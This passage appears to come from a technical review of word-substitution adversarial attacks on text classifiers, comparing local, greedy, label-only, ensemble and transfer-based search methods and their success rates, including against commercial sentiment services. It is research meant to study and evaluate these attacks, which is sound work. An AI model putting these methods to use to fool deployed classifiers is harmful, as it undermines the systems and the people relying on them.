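To analyse the problem, Liu and colleagues treat an altered text as a set. Let V contain every candidate for every word, tagged with its position. An altered text corresponds to a set S of candidates from V, and the original text corresponds to the empty set. A position can hold only one word, so S may contain at most one candidate from each Bᵢ:

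|S ∩ Bᵢ| ≤ 1 for every position i.

A rule of this form, which divides a collection into groups and limits how many members can be chosen from each, is called a partition matroid. The attacker wants the permitted set S with the highest f(S), the victim model's score for the corresponding text.

Finding the best attack is NP-hard in general. Lei and colleagues proved this by a reduction from subset-sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target. In their construction, each word stands for one number, and replacing the word removes its number from the total. The score depends on how close the total is to the target, so a method that always found the best altered text would also solve subset-sum. The formula printed in the proof maximises the distance from the target, but it should minimise that distance for the argument to work.

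NP-hardness concerns the worst case over all possible functions, so it does not show that a particular victim is hard to attack. The worst case includes functions built to encode subset-sum, and there is no reason to expect a sentiment classifier to resemble those. The attacker also needs only a text that changes the label, not the best one. TextFooler's greedy search usually fools BERT, even though it cannot guarantee the best combination.

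An attacker with only black-box access might also have to query every text if f could be any function, because only one combination might fool the victim. Search works because the attacker can usually learn something about untried combinations from the scores of nearby texts.

### When substitutions reinforce each other

Submodularity, the diminishing-returns condition behind the guarantee for greedy search, is one way to make this regularity precise. It requires that adding a candidate to a set never gains more than adding it to a subset of that set. The film example violates this condition. Substituting "crafty" in the original text raises f from 0.10 to 0.20, a gain of 0.10, but substituting it after "touching" raises f from 0.25 to 0.60, a gain of 0.35.

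Liu and colleagues give a real example from an attack on BERT trained on IMDB. Substituting "get" raised the probability of the wrong label by 2.92 millionths when it was the only change, and by 4.77 millionths when "cinema" had already been substituted. This breaks the condition, but the difference is far too small to affect the predicted label.

Some violations arise only because f is a probability. Suppose each of two substitutions adds 1 to the log-odds of the wrong label, log(p / (1 − p)), regardless of the other. If the log-odds start at −3, the probability rises from 0.047 to 0.119 and then to 0.269. The second gain is about twice the first, even though the substitutions do not interact, and greedy search would still choose correctly. The use of probabilities does not fully explain the examples above. "Crafty" multiplies the odds of the wrong label by 2.25 alone and by 4.5 after "touching".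 "Get" raises the probability by 12% alone and by 18% after "cinema".

The proofs by Lei and colleagues for two simplified networks concern sets of positions, not sets of candidates, and they depend on strict conditions.

The proof for the convolutional network assumes that its windows of words do not overlap, that its final weights are not negative, and that every permitted substitute leaves the response of each filter, or pattern detector, at least as high as before. It relies on max pooling, in which the network keeps only each filter's highest response across the text. Once one substitution has raised that maximum, another helps only by the amount its response exceeds the new maximum. Lei and colleagues also removed the softmax, the final step that turns scores into probabilities, which eliminates the effect described above.

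For the recurrent network, the hidden state must be a single number, the weights on it must be positive, and the activation function must never decrease and must be concave, so that it flattens as its input grows. ReLU is convex and tanh is concave only for positive inputs, so neither fully meets the concavity condition. The results show that diminishing returns can occur in a neural network, but they do not cover BERT or an ordinary LSTM.

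### What local search guarantees

Liu and colleagues proved a bound that does not require submodularity. If S is a local optimum and C is the best permitted set, then

2f(S) + f(V \ S) ≥ f(C) + correction terms,

where V \ S contains the candidates that S leaves out. The corrections depend on the submodularity index λ. For two candidates a and b and a set A that contains neither, take the gain from adding a to A plus the gain from adding b to A, and subtract the gain from adding both. The index for pairs is the smallest result over all choices of A, a and b. It is negative if any pair gains more together than separately. The bound multiplies this index by a number that depends on the sizes of S, C and V. When S and C are the same set, that number is |S| × |V \ S|.

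In the film example, "touching" and "crafty" gain 0.15 and 0.10 separately but 0.50 together. The index is therefore −0.25, counting permitted texts only. Local search finds the best text, with f = 0.60, and the multiplier is 2 × 2 = 4. The bound becomes

2 × 0.60 + 0.35 ≥ 0.60 − 4 × 0.25,

or 1.55 ≥ −0.40. This is true of any text, so the bound gives no information even though the search found the optimum.

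If f is submodular, the corrections are never negative, so 2f(S) + f(V \ S) ≥ f(C). Liu and colleagues then assume that some word has at least three candidates. In that case V \ S contains two or more substitutes for the same word, which the rule forbids, and they set f to 0 for forbidden sets. This gives the one-half guarantee:

f(S) ≥ ½ f(C).

This last step has a problem. Suppose a word has the candidates a, b and c. Adding c to {a} creates a forbidden set, so f falls from f({a}) to 0. Adding c to {a, b} changes nothing, because f is already 0. Adding c therefore lowers f more for the smaller set, which contradicts submodularity unless f({a}) is 0. Under this convention, a function with positive scores cannot meet both conditions of the guarantee. The one-half guarantee does hold for functions that are submodular over all sets, including forbidden ones, and never fall when a candidate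 is added. But a real victim can break the last of these conditions, because a substitution can lower its score for the wrong label.

Like the guarantee for greedy search, a valid one-half guarantee would not ensure that an attack succeeds. The minimum score it guarantees would be at most 0.5, and an attack on a two-label classifier needs a score above 0.5.

Liu and colleagues also tested how often the objective is submodular, using 100 texts each from AG News, SST-2 and IMDB. The victim models were a convolutional network, an LSTM and BERT, respectively. Only one of the 300 texts, from SST-2, had a submodular objective, so the one-half guarantee almost never applies to real attacks. However, the count does not measure how large the violations were, and many may be as small as the one involving "get" and "cinema".

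The general bound still applies to the other 299 texts, but its value depends on the index. For one SST-2 sentence with BERT as the victim, Liu and colleagues queried every possible altered text and calculated a lower bound very close to 0.5. Local search did better than this and came close to the optimum. Liu and colleagues think this result partly explains its high success rates, but a single sentence is weak evidence. The bound also has little practical use, because an attacker who has queried the whole search space already knows the best text.

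### Local search in 26 comparisons

The experiments give better evidence for local search than the theory does. Liu and colleagues replaced only the search method in five published attacks, keeping each one's candidates and filters. This produced 26 comparisons, 18 of them on text classifiers. The other eight used MORPHEUS, an attack that changes word inflections, against question-answering and translation systems. All original texts had 10 to 100 words, and an attack that changed more than 25% of the words counted as a failure.

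| Original search method | Comparisons | Change in success with local search, in points | Queries: original | Queries: local search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle swarm | 6 | −0.6 to +1.9 | 1,269–5,375 | 233–4,332 |
| Genetic algorithm | 2 | +4.7 to +9.0 | 2,257–2,989 | 128–665 |
| PWWS's greedy search | 4 | +2.8 to +8.3 | 75–153 | 165–599 |
| TextFooler's ranked greedy search | 6 | +4.7 to +14.4 | 63–128 | 259–614 |
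| MORPHEUS's greedy search, in text order | 8 | +3.9 to +8.9 | 31–55 | 49–92 |

Local search had the higher success rate in 25 of the 26 comparisons. The paper's text gives local search's gains over the genetic algorithm and the greedy methods as 2.78 to 9.04 percentage points, but its tables show gains of up to 14.35. The largest gain was against BERT on MR, where local search succeeded on 92.9% of texts and TextFooler's search on 78.6%.

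Against the particle swarm, the main benefit was a lower number of queries. The swarm's figures are averages over ten runs.

| Dataset and victim | Success: swarm | Success: local search | Queries: swarm | Queries: local search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, LSTM | 99.8% | 99.9% | 3,613 | 2,220 |
| IMDB, BERT | 94.8% | 94.2% | 5,375 | 4,332 |
| SST-2, LSTM | 93.7% | 94.1% | 1,269 | 295 |
| SST-2, BERT | 89.4% | 89.6% | 1,642 | 344 |
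| SNLI, LSTM | 72.8% | 74.7% | 2,931 | 246 |
| SNLI, BERT | 76.4% | 76.4% | 2,151 | 233 |

On SST-2 with BERT, local search needed about a fifth of the swarm's queries for almost the same success rate. Liu and colleagues say it cut queries by an order of magnitude in six of the eight comparisons with the swarm and the genetic algorithm, but the tables show reductions by factors of 3.4 to 23 in those six, with only two above ten. The reduction was smallest on IMDB, which has the longest texts. Each round of local search tests every position, so a longer text needs more queries per round and may also need more rounds. Liu and colleagues say long texts are the main case where the method needs to use fewer queries.

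On classifiers, local search succeeded more often than the ranked greedy searches in PWWS and TextFooler but used 2.2 to 5.6 times as many queries. For BERT on MR, dividing the average number of queries by the success rate gives about 163 queries per successful attack for TextFooler's search and 660 for local search. An attacker who must fool the victim with one particular text would prefer local search, while one who can choose among many texts would get more successes from the same number of queries with TextFooler's search. Liu and colleagues did not compare the methods under equal query limits, so part of the gain in success may come from making more queries.

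Deletions and exchanges contribute little to these results. Liu and colleagues also ran local search with insertions alone, which is ordinary greedy search, on the six combinations in the table above. Its success rate was 0.1 to 3.0 points lower, and it used 5% to 30% fewer queries. With these candidates, cases like the film example, where the attack succeeds only by replacing an earlier substitute, seem fairly rare. Most of the advantage over ranked search probably comes from reconsidering every unchanged word in each round. Yoo and colleagues suggest that attacks on transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT, may be "approximately submodular". The small loss from insertions alone is consistent with that, even though exact submodularity almost never holds.

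## Searching with only the predicted label, or with no queries

The searches described so far stall without the victim's scores, because most single substitutions leave the predicted label unchanged. In the film example, "A moving and clever film", none of the four single substitutions changes the label. Greedy search then has no basis for choosing "touching" over "shifting", and a ranking by deletion doesn't show whether "moving" or "clever" matters more to the prediction.

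Most label-only attacks therefore work in the opposite direction, changing many words at random until the label flips and then undoing as many changes as they can. This yields more information, as Yu, Wang and colleagues (2022) explain in *TextHacker*, because swapping a few words in a text that already fools the victim often brings back the original label, and the attacker learns which words matter. In the film example, only "A touching and crafty film" fools the victim. Restoring either original word turns the label back to "positive", so two queries show that the attack needs both substitutes.

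The objective changes too. Instead of maximising the victim's error, the attacker solves

maximise sim(x, x′), subject to label(x′) ≠ y,

where label(x′) is the victim's prediction for the altered text. The attacker can calculate the similarity privately. The victim only has to answer whether a text still fools it.

### Changing many words, then restoring them

Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2021), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, set the pattern that most later attacks follow:

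1. Replace random words with random synonyms until the label flips.
2. Put original words back where the text still fools the victim.
3. Search for a text that is closer to the original and still fools the victim.

Their third step is a genetic algorithm that selects texts for their similarity to the original, whereas Alzantot's selects for a high score on the wrong label. The attack needs no substitute model or training data, but maintaining a population takes many queries. Later papers call it HLBB, HLGA or HLA. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (2026) describes it as the first label-only attack on text, although Yu and colleagues also list TextDecepter, which appeared a few months earlier in 2020.

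TextHacker adds a memory. It keeps a table with a weight for every word and each of its four nearest counter-fitted neighbours, all starting at zero. At each step it picks up to five changed words, preferring positions with low weights, and replaces each with the original word or another candidate. One query then decides how to update the table:

- If the text still fools the victim, each new word gains 0.5 and the word it replaced loses 1. The position's total falls by 0.5, which marks it as less important.
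- If the label reverts, each new word loses 0.5 and the word it replaced gains 1. The position's total rises by 0.5, and the attack returns to the previous text.

Suppose TextHacker tries changing "touching" back to "moving" in "A touching and crafty film", and the label reverts. "Touching" then gains weight, so the attack becomes less likely to change the word in that position again. TextHacker also keeps a population of four texts and combines pairs of them, using the weights to choose each word.

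Yu and colleagues tested the attack on BERT with 2,000 queries per text, counting it as a success only if it changed less than 25% of the words. The last column shows the particle swarm, which uses the victim's scores. Yahoo is a set of questions and answers sorted into ten topics.

| Dataset | Maheshwary's attack | TextHacker | Particle swarm, with scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 54.7% | 63.2% | 45.8% |
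| IMDB | 77.0% | 81.5% | 60.3% |
| MR | 65.8% | 73.1% | 74.4% |
| Yelp | 57.1% | 63.2% | 47.9% |
| Yahoo | 82.0% | 87.2% | 64.7% |

The swarm has more information but does worse on four of the five datasets. One likely reason is that its mutation step uses up the query limit on long texts, while random substitution quickly finds a text that fools the classifier. On MR, whose texts are short, the swarm does slightly better.

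The weight table mainly reduces the number of changed words. Without it, TextHacker's success rate on IMDB fell only from 81.5% to 79.6%, but the average modification rate rose from 3.4% to 6.2%. Yu and colleagues also tested 20 texts on Amazon's sentiment service, where TextHacker succeeded on 15 (75%) and Maheshwary's attack on 13 (65%).

*SSPAttack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023, not the Liu and colleagues who proposed local search) improves a single text instead of a population. To restore original words, it first tries each one on its own and discards those that bring back the true label. It then restores the rest one by one, starting with those that most improve similarity, until the victim model predicts the true label again.

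Next, SSPAttack looks for closer substitutes. Trying every synonym of a word would take too many queries, so the attack samples five and keeps one that fools the victim as an "anchor". It then considers only synonyms that are closer to the anchor than to the original word, assuming these are more likely to fool the victim too. It tries those most similar to the original word first and keeps the first that works. In the pseudocode, the attack puts the chosen words into a fresh copy of the original text and stops as soon as the label flips, which can remove further changes.

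On AG News with BERT as the victim, SSPAttack changed 10.1% of words, compared with 13.3% for Maheshwary's attack. Both left BERT with an accuracy of 2.8% because they used the same random start. When attacks share a start and the modification rate has no limit, the later search can change the quality of the text but not the success rate.

Other attacks change how the search finds closer substitutes. TextHoaxer and LeapAttack, both from 2022, estimate which direction to move in the space of word vectors to improve the result. HQA-Attack, by the group behind SSPAttack, uses an intermediate synonym to estimate the direction for each word, so it doesn't have to query that word's whole candidate list.

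All these attacks use much the same candidate sets as attacks with score access. TextFooler uses the similarity measure mainly as a filter, whereas these attacks try to increase it as they search.

### The effect of limits on changed words

Success rates from different papers on label-only attacks are hard to compare, even when the dataset, the type of victim model and the number of queries match. With 100 queries against BERT on MR, LeapAttack succeeded on 37.6% of texts in *PivotAttack*, 63.1% in *SEP-Attack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) and 93.6% in a test by Guo and colleagues.

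Different rules for success probably explain most of this gap. Guo and colleagues set no limit on changed words, and LeapAttack changed 17% of words on average. The SEP-Attack paper requires a distance of at most 0.15 from the original text. *PivotAttack* uses a limit that starts at 10% and rises with the number of unused queries, and LeapAttack's successful texts in that study had an average modification rate of 5.0%. The victim models also differed. One BERT classified 85.0% of unaltered MR texts correctly, and another classified 96.7% correctly. The comparisons below therefore stay within one study.

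### PivotAttack: finding the words that hold the label

*PivotAttack*, from March 2026, starts from the original text instead of a heavily altered one. To get useful answers there, it replaces many words at once with the "unknown" token, which changes the label more often than a single synonym would. It looks for a pivot set, a small group of words that keeps the label in place while the other words vary. For a set S, it estimates

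p_S = the probability that the label stays the same when S is intact and other words are masked at random.

The attack builds a set one word at a time, each time adding the word that gives the highest estimate of p_S, and accepts the set once p_S appears to reach 0.85. In the review phrase "shaping one great character interaction throughline", "great" had the highest estimate of any single word, but it was below 0.85. Adding "character" raised the estimate above 0.85.

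Each estimate takes repeated queries, so the attack has to choose which sets to test further. It treats this as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses which slot machine arms to pull. Here, each arm is a candidate set, and each pull is one query with a random mask. The KL-LUCB algorithm concentrates queries on the sets whose ranking is still uncertain.

With a limit of 100 queries, the attack may use up to 80 to find the pivot set. It then replaces pivot words with candidates from their 50 nearest counter-fitted neighbours, preferring those that keep the sentence most similar to the original. If queries remain, it tries replacing other words, ranked by the estimates it already has.

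The algorithm's theoretical guarantee is very weak at the published settings. It bounds the gap between the chosen set's p_S and the best available p_S by ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. The paper sets ε to 0.9 and δ to 0.85, so the two probabilities are guaranteed only to be within 0.9 of each other at least 15% of the time.

Replacing the words in a pivot set can also fail to flip the label. If a review contains both "superb" and "delightful", keeping either word may be enough to preserve a positive label. Each would then qualify as a pivot, but if an attack replaces only one, the other may keep the label positive.

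The pivots help somewhat. Against an LSTM on MR with 100 queries, the attack succeeded on 50.6% of texts, compared with 46% when it used a random set of words. On Yelp the figures were 16.8% and 13.7%. Most of the successes therefore did not depend on finding the right pivots.

The next table compares success rates against BERT with the same 100-query limit. HyGloadAttack combines estimated gradients with word exchanges, and LimeAttack ranks words with LIME and then runs a beam search. The table omits VIWHard, which takes its candidates from a masked language model.

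| Attack | MR | SST-2 | Yahoo | Amazon reviews | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PivotAttack | 47.5% | 30.6% | 39.7% | 15.5% | 9.7% |
| HyGloadAttack | 41.3% | 25.0% | 36.0% | 16.3% | 9.7% |
| LimeAttack | 40.1% | 27.2% | 36.6% | 13.4% | 7.2% |
| TextHacker | 38.5% | 19.2% | 34.6% | 14.8% | 7.4% |
| Maheshwary's attack | 36.6% | 17.8% | 35.0% | 13.7% | 6.4% |

PivotAttack clearly leads on short reviews, but HyGloadAttack matches it on Yelp and beats it on Amazon reviews. Success rates on Yelp are low because its texts are longer. They average 133 words, so 80 queries are too few to test every word separately.

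The two phases are still recognisable, but the attack now does most of the search before it uses any candidates, by masking words to find where to make changes.

### LBA: rejecting texts before querying them

LBA, which Guo and colleagues published in July 2026, keeps the random start. Earlier attacks then settle on a word for one position at a time and seldom return to it, whereas LBA repeatedly picks a random position from those the start changed. It can therefore revise any of these positions many times, but it cannot change any others.

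At each step, LBA swaps one of these words for a random synonym and calculates a score for the new text:

π(x′) = A(x′) × Q(x′, x).

Q is the prior knowledge, which the attacker can compute without querying the victim model. It is a weighted sum of similarity to the original (0.25), reduction in the number of changed words (0.50), grammar (0.15) and fluency (0.10). A is the posterior knowledge, which comes from the victim model's outputs. LBA counts how often changing each position has produced a text that fools the victim model, then uses a softmax to turn the counts into weights. A position with five successes gets about 20 times the weight of one with two.

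LBA then accepts or rejects the new text at random, with better scores making acceptance more likely. This rule comes from Metropolis–Hastings sampling, a method for drawing samples from a distribution that is hard to sample directly. LBA queries the victim only with texts it has accepted, so a rejection uses no queries. Guo and colleagues cite the method's convergence guarantee, but the guarantee applies to long runs and gives little assurance for a run of 50 queries.

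The printed fluency formula gives text with higher perplexity a higher score, which would reward awkward wording. The program probably rewards lower perplexity, since perplexity fell when Guo and colleagues increased the weights on grammar and fluency.

They based the query limits on the average number of queries TextFooler needs, and included the random start in the count. The next table gives the smallest and largest limits they tested with BERT as the victim. All the label-only attacks share one start, so each row has a single success rate. The last three columns show the share of words changed.

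| Dataset and query limit | Success rate | TextHoaxer | HQA-Attack | LBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR, 50 | 90.7% | 21.6% | 25.2% | 14.0% |
| MR, 150 | 94.6% | 15.8% | 14.4% | 12.1% |
| AG News, 100 | 78.0% | 25.4% | 33.7% | 14.3% |
| AG News, 300 | 87.7% | 17.7% | 14.9% | 12.7% |
| Yelp, 200 | 97.1% | 17.2% | 23.7% | 8.2% |
| Yelp, 600 | 99.6% | 11.3% | 12.9% | 6.6% |
| IMDB, 400 | 87.3% | 14.1% | 17.9% | 4.2% |
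| IMDB, 1,000 | 93.3% | 8.8% | 10.1% | 3.7% |

LBA's advantage is largest when queries are scarce or texts are long. On MR with 150 queries, LBA and HQA-Attack both had an average sentence similarity of 0.874, and LBA changed only slightly fewer words.

Both parts of the score help LBA change fewer words. On MR, it changed 14.0% of words with the full score, 16.6% with Q alone and 19.6% with A alone. About 29% of the texts it accepted and queried fooled the victim, compared with 22% when it did not use the earlier answers.

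LBA uses ordinary synonym sets and removes synonyms with the wrong part of speech. Other attacks use measures such as sentence similarity and grammar checks to reject whole texts, but LBA uses them as part of its search. A grammar error makes LBA less likely to query a text, but LBA may still accept it.

### OASIS: running several attacks in turn

Different attacks fool the victim on different texts. OASIS, which Chen and colleagues published in August 2026, exploits this by running three existing attacks in a fixed order, with a shared limit of 1,000 queries. It accepts a result only if it flips the label, changes at most 10% of the words and has a similarity of at least 0.9. Otherwise, OASIS runs the next attack on the original text.

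Chen and colleagues chose the order of attacks once, using 100 MR texts and a BERT victim, and kept it for every other dataset and model. They used a genetic algorithm to search sequences of three attacks, drawn from a pool of seven, for a high success rate and a low modification rate. From the sequences that no other beat on both measures, they chose the one closest to the best values of both. That sequence was HQA-Attack, then VIWHard, then TextHacker.

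Trying every sequence might have taken no more evaluations than the genetic algorithm did. Seven attacks give 7 × 6 × 5 = 210 ordered sequences of three different attacks. The genetic algorithm had a population of 30 and ran for up to ten generations, so it could have made 330 evaluations if each generation produced 30 new sequences.

OASIS begins with HQA-Attack, so comparing it with HQA-Attack alone shows roughly what its other two attacks add. Both rows for each victim use the same limits.

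| Victim | Attack | SST-2 | AG News | Yahoo | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | HQA-Attack | 36.5% | 58.9% | 76.1% | 81.4% |
| Convolutional network | OASIS | 52.3% | 60.3% | 79.8% | 85.2% |
| LSTM | HQA-Attack | 28.4% | 42.2% | 61.7% | 81.4% |
| LSTM | OASIS | 38.7% | 42.5% | 66.1% | 89.3% |
| DistilBERT | HQA-Attack | 43.8% | 32.5% | 55.6% | 73.9% |
| DistilBERT | OASIS | 44.8% | 36.8% | 61.2% | 75.1% |

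The gains range from 0.3 to 15.8 percentage points and do not come from better search alone. VIWHard generates its candidates with a masked language model, so adding it to the sequence gives OASIS substitutes that the other two attacks may never consider. Because OASIS changes both candidate generation and search, the table cannot separate their effects.

The evidence that this sequence beats an obvious alternative is less convincing. Chen and colleagues compared it with a sequence of the three strongest single attacks, HQA-Attack, TextHoaxer and SSPAttack. Against a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 on Yahoo, this alternative succeeded on 49.5% of texts and OASIS on 56.5%. But HQA-Attack alone reached 55.8% in the main results for the same model and dataset. A sequence that starts with HQA-Attack and gives it the full query limit should do at least about as well, so the two sets of results appear inconsistent.

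The order of attacks can matter because an early attack may use up the allowed queries. A sequence that began with VIWHard and ran HQA-Attack second succeeded on only 27.3% of the same Yahoo texts.

### SEP-Attack: searching on substitute models

An attacker can avoid querying the victim during the search by training substitute models for the same task. The attacker can see the substitutes' scores and query them without limit, and then sends the finished texts to the victim. This transfer-based attack works to the extent that different classifiers make the same mistakes.

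SEP-Attack uses four substitutes at a time, drawn from BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa, an LSTM and a convolutional network. When one of these is the victim, the other four serve as substitutes. The attack combines their outputs into one confidence score:

δ(x′) = Σₙ wₙ × [pₙ(y | x′) − the highest pₙ for any other label],

where pₙ is the probability from substitute n and wₙ is its weight. A negative δ means that, on balance, the substitutes favour a wrong label. Nobody knows in advance which substitute most resembles the victim, so the attack runs with four different sets of weights. It picks these from random ones by a method that favours variety.

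For each set of weights, SEP-Attack repeats the following steps ten times:

1. Delete each word in turn and measure δ. Draw a replacement order at random, with words whose deletion lowers δ most likely to come early.
2. Go through the words in that order, giving each the synonym that lowers δ most, until the distance from the original text reaches 0.2.
3. Restore original words one at a time, each time choosing the restoration that leaves δ lowest, until the distance is below 0.15.

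The temporary excess in step 2 corrects for errors in the word ranking. If the distance is the share of changed words, the attack changes four words in a 20-word review and then restores those that turned out to matter least. Label-only attacks have a similar restoring step, but SEP-Attack can use scores to choose which words to restore.

The procedure produces up to 40 texts, and the attacker sends the most promising ten. To choose them, SEP-Attack replaces a few of the changed words with close synonyms and checks whether δ stays low, because a text that fools the substitute models only with one exact wording is less likely to fool another model. It tests a number of words equal to 2% of the text's length, rounded up, so a text of up to 50 words has only one word tested.

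Two earlier transfer-based attacks serve as comparisons, with the same limit of ten queries to a BERT victim. One runs TextFooler on a group of substitute models. The other, HAWR, derives general replacement rules from a group of models and applies them to every text, so its candidates differ.

| Attack | MR | AG News | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler on substitutes | 19.1% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 37.4% |
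| HAWR | 38.0% | 22.4% | 42.7% | 25.9% |
| SEP-Attack | 70.2% | 58.8% | 93.0% | 99.1% |

The excess in step 2 seems to matter more than the choice of weights or of texts to send. Reducing the temporary limit from 0.2 to 0.175 lowered success on AG News from 58.8% to 50.2%. Using random weights lowered it only to 57.3%, and skipping the final selection lowered it only to 58.4%. On Yelp, the paper's ablation table shows that selection raised success from 92.7% to 99.1%, but every other table gives 93.0% for the full method, so the true gain is probably 0.3 points.

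Liu and colleagues also report that SEP-Attack with ten queries beats attacks that query the victim 100 times. However, the attacks do not have equal resources. SEP-Attack needs four trained classifiers and takes about 21 seconds for an AG News text and 245 seconds for a Yelp review. For the rival attacks, 100 queries are too few to test each word of an average IMDB review once.

Tests on commercial services are more informative about transfer because the attacker doesn't know the services' training data or architecture. On 100 Yelp reviews with ten queries each, SEP-Attack had success rates of 75.3% against Google's sentiment service and 64.1% against Alibaba's, compared with 18.6% and 9.8% for HAWR.

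Candidate generation and search stay almost the same when the attacker can't query the victim model during the search. SEP-Attack still lists synonyms for each word and runs a score-guided search over them, but it does so on models that the attacker owns. The attacker uses the victim model only at the end, after choosing which finished texts to send. An attacker allowed a single submission would have to rely on the top-ranked text.

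## How much each phase contributes to attack success

TextFooler reported a higher success rate than the genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues, but it also used a looser word-vector filter. To find out whether the search or the filter explained the gap, Morris and colleagues ran both searches with the same candidates and filters. They attacked BERT on 1,000 MR texts, once with TextFooler's filters and once with TFAdjusted's much stricter ones.

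| Filters | Search | Success rate | Queries | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | Ranked greedy | 91.1% | 77 | 18.9% |
| TextFooler's | Genetic | 95.0% | 3,226 | 17.2% |
| TFAdjusted's | Ranked greedy | 10.6% | 27 | 11.1% |
| TFAdjusted's | Genetic | 12.0% | 4,432 | 11.0% |

With the same filters, the genetic search succeeded slightly more often than TextFooler's search, so TextFooler's reported advantage came from its looser filters. The genetic search used 42 times as many queries as TextFooler's under the loose filters and 164 times as many under the strict ones. Changing the filters moved the success rate by more than 80 percentage points, compared with at most 3.9 for changing the search.

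### How the search space limits the search

A search can only find texts that the search space contains. The success rate is therefore a product of two shares:

success rate = c × r.

Here c is the share of attacked texts for which the search space contains at least one altered text that fools the victim, and r is the share of those for which the search finds one. The candidates and filters alone determine c, while r depends on the search and on how easy it is to find a fooling text in the space. Measuring c exactly would require querying every permitted text, but c is at least as high as the success rate of the best search.

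Yoo and colleagues ran ten search methods in three fixed search spaces, with no limit on queries. Every space required substitutes to have the same part of speech as the original word, and no search could change stop words or change the same word twice. The other filters differed:

- The embedding space took counter-fitted neighbours with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 and required a BERTScore of at least 0.9 for the whole text.
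- The HowNet space required only the BERTScore.
- The WordNet space required a sentence-encoder similarity of at least 0.9 instead.

The next table gives their results for seven of the methods against BERT on 500 MR texts. "Random order" is a version of ranked greedy search that visits the words in random order instead of ranking them.

| Search method | Embeddings: success | Embeddings: queries | HowNet: success | HowNet: queries | WordNet: success | WordNet: queries |
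|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 17.6% | 12 | 48.8% | 49 | 53.4% | 24 |
| Ranked by deletion | 17.0% | 29 | 53.6% | 59 | 54.0% | 40 |
| Ranked by PWWS's score | 21.0% | 41 | 73.6% | 205 | 58.2% | 71 |
| Greedy | 20.6% | 35 | 78.6% | 214 | 59.4% | 69 |
| Beam, b = 8 | 21.8% | 175 | 81.2% | 632 | 65.8% | 303 |
| Genetic | 21.8% | 516 | 80.0% | 1,670 | 65.6% | 1,063 |
| Particle swarm | 21.8% | 2,413 | 82.4% | 2,039 | 65.4% | 2,078 |

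In the embedding space, the last three methods all reach 21.8%. This suggests that c is about 22% and that these searches find nearly every text that can be found. Ranking by deletion finds at most 17.0 / 21.8, or 78%, of them. In the HowNet space it finds at most 65%, and the gap between it and the best search grows from 4.8 points to 28.8. A better search therefore gains little in a space with few fooling texts and can gain much more in one with many that a simple search misses.

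Moving greedy search from the embedding space to the HowNet space raised its success rate from 20.6% to 78.6%. The embedding space also had a word-vector threshold of 0.9, so this increase doesn't measure the effect of HowNet alone. When Morris and colleagues removed only that threshold from TFAdjusted, success on MR rose from 10.6% to 52.9%.

Yoo and colleagues ran the same comparison on five combinations of victim and dataset. The next table shows, in percentage points, how far the best search exceeded ranking by deletion in each space. The last column shows how much greedy search gained from moving to the HowNet space.

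| Victim and dataset | Better search, embeddings | Better search, HowNet | Better search, WordNet | Greedy: embeddings to HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Yelp | 13.5 | 4.7 | 20.6 | 53.7 |
| BERT, MR | 4.8 | 28.8 | 11.8 | 58.0 |
| BERT, SNLI | 1.6 | 4.6 | 5.9 | 67.5 |
| LSTM, Yelp | 5.8 | 3.6 | 9.1 | 45.2 |
| LSTM, MR | 2.8 | 8.8 | 4.4 | 49.2 |

A better search raised attack success by 8.7 points on average, and the larger candidate space raised it by 54.7. On Yelp with HowNet candidates, a better search could add little because ranking words by deletion already succeeded on 91.9% of texts against BERT and 95.2% against the LSTM.

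Greedy search achieved most of the best search method's gain over ranking by deletion, and it reached at least 84% of the best method's success rate in all 15 cases. Of the more elaborate methods, the particle swarm beat a beam of width 8 by an average of 1.2 points, nearly all of it on Yelp, but used about six times as many queries. The genetic algorithm beat the same beam in only one case and used more queries in 11. Ranking by PWWS's score took more queries than greedy search in eight cases, and its average success rate across the table was about 1.5 points lower. Yoo and colleagues question whether PWWS's ranking is useful, since greedy search is more effective and ranking by deletion uses fewer queries.

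### When random choice is nearly enough

If the embedding space holds so few fooling texts, a crude search might find most of them. Berger and colleagues tested this with BERT on MR and SNLI. Their simplest baseline visits the words in random order and tries one random substitute for each, keeping it if the victim's output moves towards a wrong label. A second version, continued sampling, repeats this process until the label flips or it reaches a maximum number of samples. A third version makes one pass but always takes the permitted neighbour farthest from the original word.

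They ran these baselines with the embedding space's filters and then with no filters, drawing on each word's 50 nearest neighbours. The table gives the results on MR.

| Search method | Filtered: success | Filtered: queries | Unfiltered: success | Unfiltered: queries | Unfiltered: words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random pass | 11.5% | 5 | 68.3% | 12 | 50.6% |
| Farthest neighbour | 12.3% | 5 | 78.3% | 11 | 27.1% |
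| Continued sampling | 17.3% | 15 | 98.7% | 16 | 37.5% |
| Ranked by deletion | 17.0% | 30 | 99.8% | 148 | 16.4% |
| Greedy | 20.6% | 35 | 100% | 1,112 | 9.2% |
| Particle swarm | 22.0% | 2,456 | 100% | 4,010 | 10.5% |

With the filters on, continued sampling did as well as ranking by deletion and used half as many queries. The best search, the particle swarm, reached only 22.0% attack success. The likely reason is the threshold of 0.9, which leaves an average of 0.72 neighbours per word. Words that have any neighbours have 2.63 on average, so only about 27% of the vocabulary can change. If the words of a 20-word review were typical of the vocabulary, about five of them could change, which gives roughly 3.63⁵ ≈ 630 texts. The remaining filters would reduce that number further, leaving few combinations to search.

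Berger and colleagues adapted an attack from image classification that estimates the gradient from pairs of queries. Their version samples a word's neighbours, estimates which direction in the embedding space raises the victim model's error, and moves to the nearest word in that direction. With filters, it succeeded on 20.4% of MR texts, about the same as greedy search, and on 21.2% of SNLI pairs, about one percentage point more than any other method. They conclude that these benchmark tasks are too easy and the filters too strict for useful research on search methods.

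The random baselines also use the victim's scores to decide which substitutes to keep, so continued sampling is itself a simple search. These results therefore don't show that an attacker can do without search. Continued sampling also has an advantage, because it can change the same word more than once and so reach texts that the other methods can't.

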